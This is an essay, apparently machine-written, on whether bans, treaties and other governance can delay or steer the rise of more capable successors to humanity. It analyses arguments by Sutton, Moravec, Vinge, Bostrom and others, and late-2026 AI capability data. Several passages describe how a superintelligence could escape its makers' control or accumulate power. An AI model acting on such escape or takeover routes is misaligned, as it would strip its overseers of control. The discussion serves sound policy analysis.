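# Can governance slow or steer the development of more capable successors to humanity?

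## What counts as a successor, and what could governance do about one?

A successor to humanity is a being or population, artificial or descended from humans, that is more capable than present humans and comes to control most resources and decisions. Succession is the transfer of that control from present-day kinds of humans. Science fiction has long explored the idea, and it has become a question for governments too since companies began trying in earnest to build software that outthinks people. Some writers hold that no society can prevent succession. Others answer that laws, professional rules and international agreements have restrained tempting technologies before, and could delay or shape succession too.

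A successor must meet both parts of the definition. A chess program can beat every human but controls nothing, so it is not a successor. A family that seized most of the world's wealth would control a great deal, but its members would be ordinary humans, and the problem would be tyranny, not succession. Succession could also happen without conquest, if people signed over one decision after another because machines decide better or more cheaply. Commentators were arguing about this in November 2026 under the name "Handoverism". In *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how people who build very powerful AIs would avoid handing power to them.

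### The candidate routes

Several routes to a successor come up often. On the AI route, companies train software that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work (the usual meaning of "superintelligence"), and that software ends up in charge. On the genetic route, parents select or edit embryos for health, intelligence or temperament, and after some generations their descendants outperform everyone else. On a third route, people use brain implants to add memory, speed or skills.

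The last route is brain emulation, or "uploading". In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) describes this as slicing and scanning a preserved brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scans, and running that network on a powerful computer. If that worked, the result would be a mind in software, and copying it might take minutes or hours. The genetic route is slower because every improvement has to wait for children to grow up.

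### Succession, extinction and approval

Succession and extinction can each happen without the other. An asteroid could kill everyone and leave no successor. Successors could also run the world while billions of ordinary humans live on, comfortably or otherwise, with little or no say over events. The genetic route could produce successors without anyone dying early.

Bostrom also distinguishes succession from extinction. He sorts long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a permanent plateau and "posthumanity", by which he means a radical change in the human condition. Posthumanity is broader than succession, because it would also include unmodified people who have vastly better technology and still manage their own affairs. Some successors might kill everyone, and that fear drives much of the argument over AI policy, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

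Predicting that succession will happen is also different from judging that it would be good. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton called succession inevitable and encouraged people to think positively about it, though he granted that it could turn out badly. Patel accepted every step of the argument but stayed worried. He pointed out that a coming generation of Nazis would be human too, and people would still be alarmed at handing power to them. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to take over and was not much alarmed, because he thought of them as humanity's "mind children".

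Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes Moravec as one ingredient of an ideology that Kulveit considers false and dangerous. He objects in particular that its defenders retreat to a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen and may even be desirable, and then carry on as if they had shown that whatever form arrives by default will be good. He is right that the second claim needs a separate argument. Likewise, opponents' horror at succession is no evidence that anyone can stop it.

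### Prevent, delay, steer

Governance might aim to prevent succession permanently, delay it or steer it. Delaying a technology means making it arrive later than it otherwise would. Steering it means changing which versions arrive, in what order, under whose control and with what safeguards.

Suppose that in 2030 forty countries ban an implant that doubles a person's memory. Without the ban, the first clinic would have opened in 2032. The ban scares off investors and most of the surgeons who could do the work, but a small team in a country outside the agreement opens a clinic in 2047. The ban failed to prevent the implant permanently, but it delayed it by fifteen years. If engineers spent those years working out how to remove the implant safely, and the 2047 model has that feature, then the ban also helped steer the technology. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about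 whether the ban worked, because they could be judging it by different goals.

In real cases, nobody can observe the 2032 date, so any estimate of delay depends on a guess about when the technology would have come without the ban. A lot of disagreement about delay comes from unstated differences in that guess.

Prevention is also difficult because there are several routes to a successor. A perfect worldwide ban on editing embryos would do nothing about AI. But one illegal clinic would not bring about succession, since a few people with excellent memories would not hold most of the world's resources. A ban that is sometimes broken can therefore still hold off succession, if the advantage spreads slowly enough from the first users.

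### The instruments

The kit is fairly small, and most of it is familiar from medicine, weapons and finance.

- A ban forbids an activity, with fines or prison for anyone who does it anyway.
- A licence lets a party go ahead only on conditions, which a regulator can tighten or withdraw.
- Liability makes whoever builds or sells a product pay for the harm it causes. It forbids nothing, but it makes carelessness expensive.
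- Funding rules settle what public money may pay for. They matter a great deal in fields that live on grants and much less where private investors pay.
- Professional norms are rules that doctors, scientists or engineers enforce on one another, for example by refusing to publish or hire people who break them.
- Export controls stop a country's own firms from selling key equipment or know-how abroad.
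- Treaties commit states to restrain themselves and the firms under them, sometimes with inspections.

A single state can adopt nearly all of these measures alone, but it then has to worry about the states that don't. Treaties are meant to address that problem, but they bind only the states that join.

The worry has a general form. Suppose two bakeries share a street, and both owners would like Sundays off. The neighbourhood buys the same amount of bread each week whatever the opening hours. If one shop closes on Sunday, the other can take its customers by opening. If one opens, the other has to open too or lose trade. So both owners work on Sundays, even though they would sell just as much bread if both closed.

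In a collective action problem, each party's best move leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. For example, two shop owners may both want to close on Sundays but stay open for fear of losing customers to each other. A town rule that closes both shops gives both owners what they wanted. An AI company or government that would prefer a slower pace may be in a similar position if it expects its rivals to carry on, though people dispute whether AI development has this structure.

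### Where things stand in late 2026

AI is by far the most advanced of the four routes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best-known measure of such models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks and then finds how long a task the models can complete, measured in human working time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this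 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The models do much worse where the work calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that developers get their largest gains by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which works much better for code and mathematics than for choosing a research direction.

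Mowshowitz, a commentator, reports in a weekly roundup that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The roundup is weak evidence for such a major result.

Models look less capable when tested on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often AI agents succeed at research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

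In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that workplace data of this kind deserve more trust than benchmark charts such as METR's, which he thinks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a good case about AI's current abilities, but the upward trend is harder to dispute, since OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

A separate METR study caused the most alarm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI is already speeding up AI development. Their central estimate was that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mainly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives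 the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The doubling is still a serious estimate by people who saw the data.

Human enhancement has produced nothing comparable. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, which many countries forbid, but he was trying to make them resistant to HIV, not more capable. Some companies offer to score embryos on many small genetic variants at once, but this only helps parents choose among embryos they already have, so it can't produce a child the couple couldn't have had by chance. Brain implants have let some paralysed patients move a cursor by thought, which restores a lost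 ability but adds none above the normal range. As for emulation, researchers published a full wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but that brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

Even a perfect genetic edit made today would not produce its first adult until the mid-2040s, so AI gets most of the attention. But preventing succession permanently would also require addressing the slower routes.

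### What the disagreement turns on

The Sunday rule works for the bakeries because little money is at stake, only two shops have to comply, anyone walking past can see whether a shop is open, and the town can drop the rule next year if it goes badly. A rule on successors may differ in all four ways, and people who disagree about what governance can do tend to disagree about how large those differences are.

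If a more capable AI is only a better product, a country that abstains from building it loses some income. But if each system also speeds up the building of the next, an early lead grows, and the disadvantage of abstaining grows every month. METR's estimate of this speedup has a wide range. A rival who works 1.3 times as fast is a minor problem, but one who works three times as fast may soon be out of reach.

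The leading AI models are close in capability. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that they tie at 62 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis when Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum setting. China's Alibaba released a new model in the same two weeks of November as the American companies. A halt would therefore need several firms and at least two governments to take part, though that is still far fewer parties than there are fertility clinics in the world.

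Outsiders can spot the training of a leading AI model more easily than the work of an embryology laboratory, because the training takes warehouses full of specialised chips and the laboratory fits on one floor of an office block. But seeing a warehouse doesn't tell them what is being done inside. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's premises with the company's consent, and most of their best evidence was still never made public.

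How long restraint must last depends on its purpose. A few years might be enough to finish a particular piece of safety research or negotiate a treaty. Permanent prevention is a much harder task. Bostrom points out that a decision to give up development would have to hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond, with no country or underground movement able to continue the research.

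## What is the argument that succession cannot be prevented?

Richard Sutton's case for inevitability begins with the observation that nobody is in a position to make such a decision for humanity. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial, error and reward. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave the argument in four steps:

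1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. If a ban on AI held perfectly but people turned to gene editing and implants instead, these augmented humans would become the most intelligent agents, and the fourth step would apply to them. He left open whether the outcome would be good. He made the same four points in a keynote in Shanghai that month, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

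BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes another keynote, in which Sutton objected to calls for pausing AI or limiting its computing power. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", where people or machines with different goals work together to mutual benefit. This political view is separate from the four-step argument, since someone could accept all four steps and still want strict regulation, or reject them and still dislike central control. His warning suggests that he thinks regulation can have some effect, even if only a bad one.

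### Older versions

Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion from evolution. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) distinguishes two kinds of human heredity, DNA and the culture that people pass on through example, language, books and machines. Culture changes much faster than DNA and already holds far more information, but so far it has depended on living humans. Fully intelligent robots would end that dependence. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover", in which machines that can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves pass culture from one generation of machines to the next without human biology.

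This explains how succession could happen without anyone choosing it, since each generation would hand over only a little more than the last. But it shows only that culture *could* continue without humans. Moravec relies on competition to argue that it will.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expects voters to live on taxes from fully automated industries. Poorer countries could attract these industries by taxing them less, because the firms would no longer need a trained workforce. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the firms away and lose the income. Moravec is discussing tax here, but the same logic implies that a country that banned the firms would become poorer while the firms carried on elsewhere. He also expects some people to evade bans on radical enhancement in secret, because they would badly want to leave their biology behind.

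In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argues that progress towards greater-than-human intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he writes, that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first." But he also thinks people could shape how this transition begins. He compares it to an avalanche that a small push can set off, though he admits that nobody may know which push is right.

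### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, took such forecasts seriously but drew the opposite lesson. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argues that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) share a new danger because their products could copy themselves. He thought small groups could also use these technologies, since they would require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

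Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which two international conventions on biological and chemical weapons later built on. He admitted that relinquishing commercial technologies would be harder. Inspectors would need access to private firms on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce people's privacy and threaten trade secrets. Scientists would need a strong code of ethics and the courage to report colleagues who broke it. He still considered verification difficult but solvable.

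In *Promise + Peril*, his reply that October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) agrees with Joy that the technologies are feasible and the dangers real, but rejects giving up whole fields. He argues that nanotechnology is the result of miniaturisation across all of technology, and that many separate projects are pursuing it for different reasons. In his view, a country that gave up such progress would commit "economic suicide", and a broad ban would also push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

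Another critic, the futurist Max More, argues in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that nobody could persuade every company, government and hidden group to stop, and that coercing them would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil, however, was willing to accept a fair amount of policing, including computer-assisted surveillance.

Kurzweil partly agrees with Joy. He supports what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and says that he and Joy disagree about how much to give up. His point about underground research is better as a warning about who would do the work than as proof that a ban would achieve nothing. A secret laboratory can't advertise for staff, raise money openly or order unusual equipment without attracting attention, so it will usually be slower.

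Both men also expected the technologies they wrote about to become cheap and easy to hide. So far, leading AI has been expensive and hard to hide, because companies train it in enormous data centres. That makes Joy's proposal more practical for AI than he expected, at least until smaller groups can build equally capable systems.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom states the claim about technology most carefully. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

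Bostrom's reason is that general progress makes neglected projects easier, and he suggests that eventually even a tiny effort will be enough. Suppose every country closes its AI laboratories but keeps improving chips for weather forecasting, brain scanners for medicine and statistical methods for drug trials. A project that would have taken thousands of engineers in the year of the ban might take a dozen people a century later.

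He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science in general continues.

A permanent ban on superintelligence that left the rest of science alone would be a case of this latter kind. Citing the conjecture therefore can't prove that such a ban must fail, because the conjecture already assumes that it will. The ban's success would depend on whether Bostrom is right that progress elsewhere will keep making superintelligence easier to build, and on whether enforcement can keep up. He also notes that people won't necessarily use a capability they have, so the conjecture alone doesn't imply succession.

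### Filling the gaps

Sutton's second and third steps already assert that people will build superintelligence. His first step, the lack of a world authority, can therefore only be a reason to believe them: nobody is there to stop the researchers. But that reasoning depends on a claim about what it takes to stop them, which he leaves out. With this and the other missing premises added, the argument looks like this:

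1. Scientific and technological work will continue. (This is Bostrom's condition.)
2. Minds more capable than present humans are possible, and if the work continues, somebody will eventually create them unless others stop every builder for good. (These are Sutton's second and third steps.)
3. No authority governs humanity, people do not agree on how the world should be run, and this will not change. (This is his first step, extended into the future.)
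4. Without such an authority or agreement, no coalition can stop every builder for good. (Unstated.)
5. One builder is enough: once anyone has created such minds, they are here to stay. (Unstated.)
6. The most capable minds will eventually hold most resources and decisions, even where law and ownership resist. (This is his fourth step, with an unstated addition about law and ownership.)

Anyone who accepts all six has to accept that succession will happen. "Builder" here includes a clinic that enhances people.

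The claim that more capable minds are possible looks strong. In 1993 Vinge listed some reasons to doubt it, including arguments against machine intelligence by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. He also mentioned researchers who thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed. If they were right, the hardware of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. These doubts look weaker now, given what AI models can do. In his second step, Sutton claims more than he needs to, because companies have built capable models without a good theory of how intelligence works.

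There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at human level. In the interview, Patel gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that could beat any human at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. Human performance was clearly not the limit in Go, though one narrow game doesn't show how far general intelligence can advance.

Scientific work could still end in a catastrophe that might prevent succession, but hardly anyone would call that a success for governance.

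### Could a coalition stop every builder?

A treaty on one technology doesn't require agreement on how the world should be run. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons while they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other. Sutton's first step is true, but it is weak evidence that no coalition could ban one technology.

A defender of Sutton could answer that superintelligence is much more tempting, and so harder to give up. Joy concedes part of this. He thought nuclear weapons were an easier case than the newer technologies, because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and radioactivity helped others detect tests. More points out that even nuclear weapons spread, despite being terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

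How bad the nuclear record looks depends on the goal. Some eighty years after the first test, nine of the world's nearly two hundred countries have nuclear weapons. That would be an excellent result for a policy meant to slow the spread of a technology, but a failure for one that had to stop everyone from building it. So the claim that no coalition can prevent succession relies heavily on the separate claim that one builder is enough to bring it about.

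Sutton also gives no reason to think the world will always lack a central authority. A world government strong enough to enforce a ban (one form of what Bostrom calls a singleton) might be undesirable or very unlikely, but Sutton has to rule it out to show that succession is inevitable.

### When is "eventually"?

None of the four steps contains a date, so the conclusion would be equally true if succession came in 2040 or in 2740. BetaKit reports that Sutton sees a one in four chance of something like human-level AI by 2030 and a one in two chance by 2040, but this forecast doesn't follow from his argument. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based that on trends in computer hardware.

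This limits what a government can learn from the argument. Doctors are useful even though all their patients eventually die. Most people would likewise consider it very important if a treaty could delay succession by three hundred years, and all six premises could still be true.

The defender might reply that three hundred years is very short compared with the whole future, and that any ban will fail given enough time. That is true only under certain conditions. If the risk of failure stays the same every year, a ban is almost certain to fail eventually. For example, with an invented risk of 1% a year, a worldwide ban has about a 37% chance of surviving one century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five.

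But the risk might fall over time, perhaps because inspectors get better and people lose interest in what they have given up. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years, the chance that the ban *never* fails is also about 37%. Failure is certain over an endless future only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough.

Bostrom's point about neglected projects is the best reason to expect that a ban on superintelligence won't hold. If ordinary progress in chips and software makes superintelligence cheaper to build each decade, the authorities have to keep tightening the ban just to stop the yearly risk from rising. Defenders of the argument can reasonably say that a permanent ban would be hard to sustain, and harder as time goes on. To show that succession is inevitable, they would have to show that no enforcement could ever keep up.

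### Is one builder enough?

The claim that succession cannot be prevented is probably false for genetic enhancement, because governments would have decades to respond to an illegal clinic. It is much more plausible for AI, because software can be copied quickly and can help build its own replacement.

Carl Shulman's (2011) argument about military advantage supports the argument that succession cannot be prevented. He considers an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve the technology that produces them. A rival only a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind. Shulman thinks a gap that large is much more likely than an ordinary technological lead to let the leading power safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. If so, a coalition that failed to stop the first builder might not get another chance.

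A six-month lead would amount to many technological generations only if AI accelerated progress very sharply. If AI only doubled the speed of progress, a rival six months behind would be missing what used to be a year's progress, which would be a serious but much smaller disadvantage.

A builder who disarmed everyone else might only set up a dictatorship in which a few officials control an obedient machine. Those officials could also stop anyone else from building more capable minds.

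Vinge would have expected the officials to lose control. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have what felt like years to find a way out. He also argues that building strict rules into the machine's mind would make it less able, so competition would favour more dangerous versions. This second argument is much weaker if the builder has already disarmed its competitors.

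### How does intelligence become power?

Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power, is the least developed. The most intelligent people in a country usually don't run it, but work for people who have money, votes or an army. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* argues that even beings far beyond ordinary humans would have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power.

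The obvious answer is that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a far more intelligent machine. Vinge says such a machine would no more be humans' tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. That may be right, but humans might write the machine's laws and design its motives, which chimpanzees never did for humans. The comparison also doesn't explain how power would pass to the machine. The older writers suggest at least two ways besides military force.

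One reason given is competition for resources. In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec compares humans with the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which, he says, died out after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He argues that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. But he adds that no such market exists, and that governments could use taxes to support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while."

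The other reason is that people may come to depend on machines. Joy saw some merit in an argument he quotes from Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more decisions because machines would decide better. Eventually the system would become too complicated for humans to run, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. This could happen without anyone seizing power or breaking a law.

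In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec himself describes how people could use law and ownership to resist succession. He points out that a machine can replace a worker but not a shareholder, who keeps collecting dividends until he sells. Robots would have no vote, and human voters could tax automated companies, dissolve those that misbehaved and require designers to build obedience to the law into the rest. They could also require law-abiding companies to act together against one that broke the law. If all this worked, machines much more capable than humans could serve people for generations. But that depends on the large assumption that designers can reliably give a superintelligence the motives they intend.

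Even so, Moravec doesn't think humans would stay in control of everything. He expects companies to understand their customers so well that they can steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". He would also let people turn themselves into machines without limit if they gave up their legal rights as humans and left Earth. These minds could then grow freely, and would presumably come to hold far more resources than the voters on Earth. That would still be succession, though much gentler than what happened to the marsupials.

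## Is the path of technology fixed in advance?

Sutton never explains why no coalition could stop everyone from building a more capable mind. One possible reason is technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives fix the course of technology, whatever people choose. If this view is right, a ban would fail even if governments agreed on it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

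The valley floor in this picture is full automation, meaning AI that does every job without human help. Their example is cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Full automation would not amount to succession if people owned the robots and voted on the laws, as Moravec imagined, but it would remove one of the main reasons for leaving decisions to humans.

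### The evidence for a fixed path

Much of the essay's evidence concerns inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, unaware of each other, worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly the same telephone, with Bell's the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

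The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that scientists normally make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues infer that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 did not exist until about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

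Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than ten thousand years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues take this as a sign that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

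Barnett and colleagues later narrow their claim to account for technologies that people have held back, such as nuclear power. They argue that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs only a little more, but they expect every attempt at prevention to fail when a technology gives its users "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

The rule is only about prevention. In the next sentence, Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying such a technology, or regulating its use, may be possible. That is hard to reconcile with their opening claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, because delay and regulation would be other choices. They argue that delay would be a mistake because automation will bring medical cures and great wealth, but this has no bearing on whether delay is possible.

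The rule also has little bearing on the genetic route. Barnett and colleagues say that nobody has developed human cloning because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. The same goes for editing or selecting embryos. So even if they are right about AI, they have given no reason to think that governments couldn't stop enhanced humans from taking over.

### What multiple discovery proves

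Simultaneous inventions are easy to find. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 in 1922. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives more recent cases, such as the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. But Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists only show that several people can have the same idea. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to start with a full set of inventions and count how many were also invented independently by someone else.

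Such a count might also be too low. People who were close to the same invention usually stop working on it once they hear that someone else has made it, so historians never learn of them.

Potter also gives a reason to doubt that an invention quickly follows once its ingredients exist. In a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, he says the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put them together. He thinks such delays may be common. The maser was also a simultaneous invention, since Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed it independently in the Soviet Union at about the same time. Wartime radar work plausibly explains the timing, because it had left physicists in several countries with microwave equipment and a lot of practice. If so, the date of the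 invention depended partly on what governments had chosen to fund.

If Merton was right that simultaneous discovery is the normal case, removing one inventor changes little. If Bell had died in 1875, Americans would probably have bought Gray's telephone instead.

A rule binding *every* inventor might still change a lot. Bell and Gray worked independently, but they lived under the same laws, so a ban on telephones would have applied to both at once. Nobody tried such a ban, so their race to the patent office doesn't show what effect one would have had.

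As a hypothetical example, suppose ten people are working separately on a device, each with an independent 30% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Without one of them, it is still about 96%. But if a ban scares off investors and staff, so that each person's chance drops to 3%, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 26%.

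A determinist can reply that ten people is too low an estimate. If a thousand were trying, the ban would have to cut each one's chance to about 0.03% to work as well. So the ban's effectiveness depends heavily on how many people could build the device and whether any of them live beyond its reach. Pairs of inventors like Hall and Héroult show only that more than one person could do it.

Multiple discovery is a better argument against acting alone. If an engineer refuses on principle to work on automation, someone else may do the job instead. But Mechanize is trying to recruit engineers, and if one engineer more or less makes no difference, hiring one won't speed up automation either.

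Luke Drago makes a similar complaint in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that Marx called the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Drago says that anyone who truly believes a cause is inevitable has no need to work for it. He too has a business interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help individuals compete.

That goes a little too far, because someone can think an outcome is certain and still want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues ask for help to "accelerate the inevitable", so they must believe that effort changes when it happens. But other people can use the same belief to justify trying to delay it.

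Drago thinks people's choices have already brought general AI decades closer. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Decades is probably an overestimate, since somebody else might have published a similar design a few years later. But even a few years would help a government that needed time to prepare.

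### Unused wheels and lost machines

Drago also disputes the comparison between isolated societies. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to run on them. The usual explanation is that they lacked animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs, not to pull carts.

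This case counts against the view that people always use a good invention once they have it. It counts less against the narrow rule, because a wheelbarrow offers no quick and overwhelming advantage. The neighbouring peoples had no carts either, so nobody lost a war because they lacked them.

Other inventions disappeared for centuries. In the second century BC the Greeks built a mechanical computer that tracked the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. A technology can therefore be absent for centuries after it becomes possible. But nobody planned these losses, so they are weak evidence about whether a government could cause such a delay on purpose.

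How similar the Aztecs and the Spanish were also depends on how coarsely one describes them. Both had professional armies, but the Spanish also had steel, horses and ocean-going ships. Two societies can have "roughly the same technologies" and still differ enough to determine which one conquers the other. This matters for steering because an AI that obeys its owners and one that escapes their control could both count as the same technology in a coarse enough description.

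### Competition as the driving force

Many scholars of technology would reject determinism outright. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) say that their field has "conclusively rejected" it. They think it serves the few people who hold concentrated wealth and power, because it makes those people's choices look inevitable. That may be true, but a convenient belief can still be correct. They also define determinism as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and a person could reject that idea and still think that nobody can stop AI.

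Their example of an alternative path is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model whose developers put efficiency and access ahead of scale. It shows that developers can make different choices. But DeepSeek is a large language model, like its American rivals, so a determinist could cite it as evidence too.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe took determinism more seriously in a 2015 article. He observed that people mostly use the word to dismiss views they dislike, and he offered a mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, that could make a version of determinism true. On this account, competition for wealth and military power limits the paths along which technology and the societies that use it develop.

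At first, groups freely adopt or refuse a technology for many reasons, including religion, fashion and local politics. Some of those choices make a group richer or stronger in war, and that group then grows, conquers its neighbours or frightens them into copying it. After enough time, most of the surviving groups use the same technology, although each one chose it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalls an old argument that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. He agrees that technology opens the door, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

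Japan's rulers closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s, and for two centuries it took up few of the new weapons and machines that Europeans were building. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. The earlier two-century delay would be hard to explain if technology advanced on its own. On Dafoe's account, Japan could do without the new technology while it was safe from stronger rivals, but had to adopt it once they could reach the country.

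So the pressure to adopt new technology should rise and fall with rivalry, and some evidence suggests it does. PoliSciData, which summarises political science research, reports a study finding that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is more widely spread among them and they compete more. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the rate of adoption, which fits competition being the cause. However, the study is about adopting technologies, and a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from inventing it.

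Dafoe also thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Someone who studies one factory for five years will see managers and engineers arguing over designs, with office politics settling many of the arguments, but a researcher comparing continents over five centuries will mostly see the groups that survived.

Dafoe's account leaves more room for governance than the picture of a stream and a valley, because at least one group has to go ahead before competition can push the others. If every group able to build a technology kept to a ban, nobody would gain an advantage that the rest had to match. But a ban with a few holdouts is fragile, because the other groups would have to match any advantage the holdouts gained. Competition also favours whatever gives a group an advantage, even if nobody likes the result.

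### Choices that survive determinism

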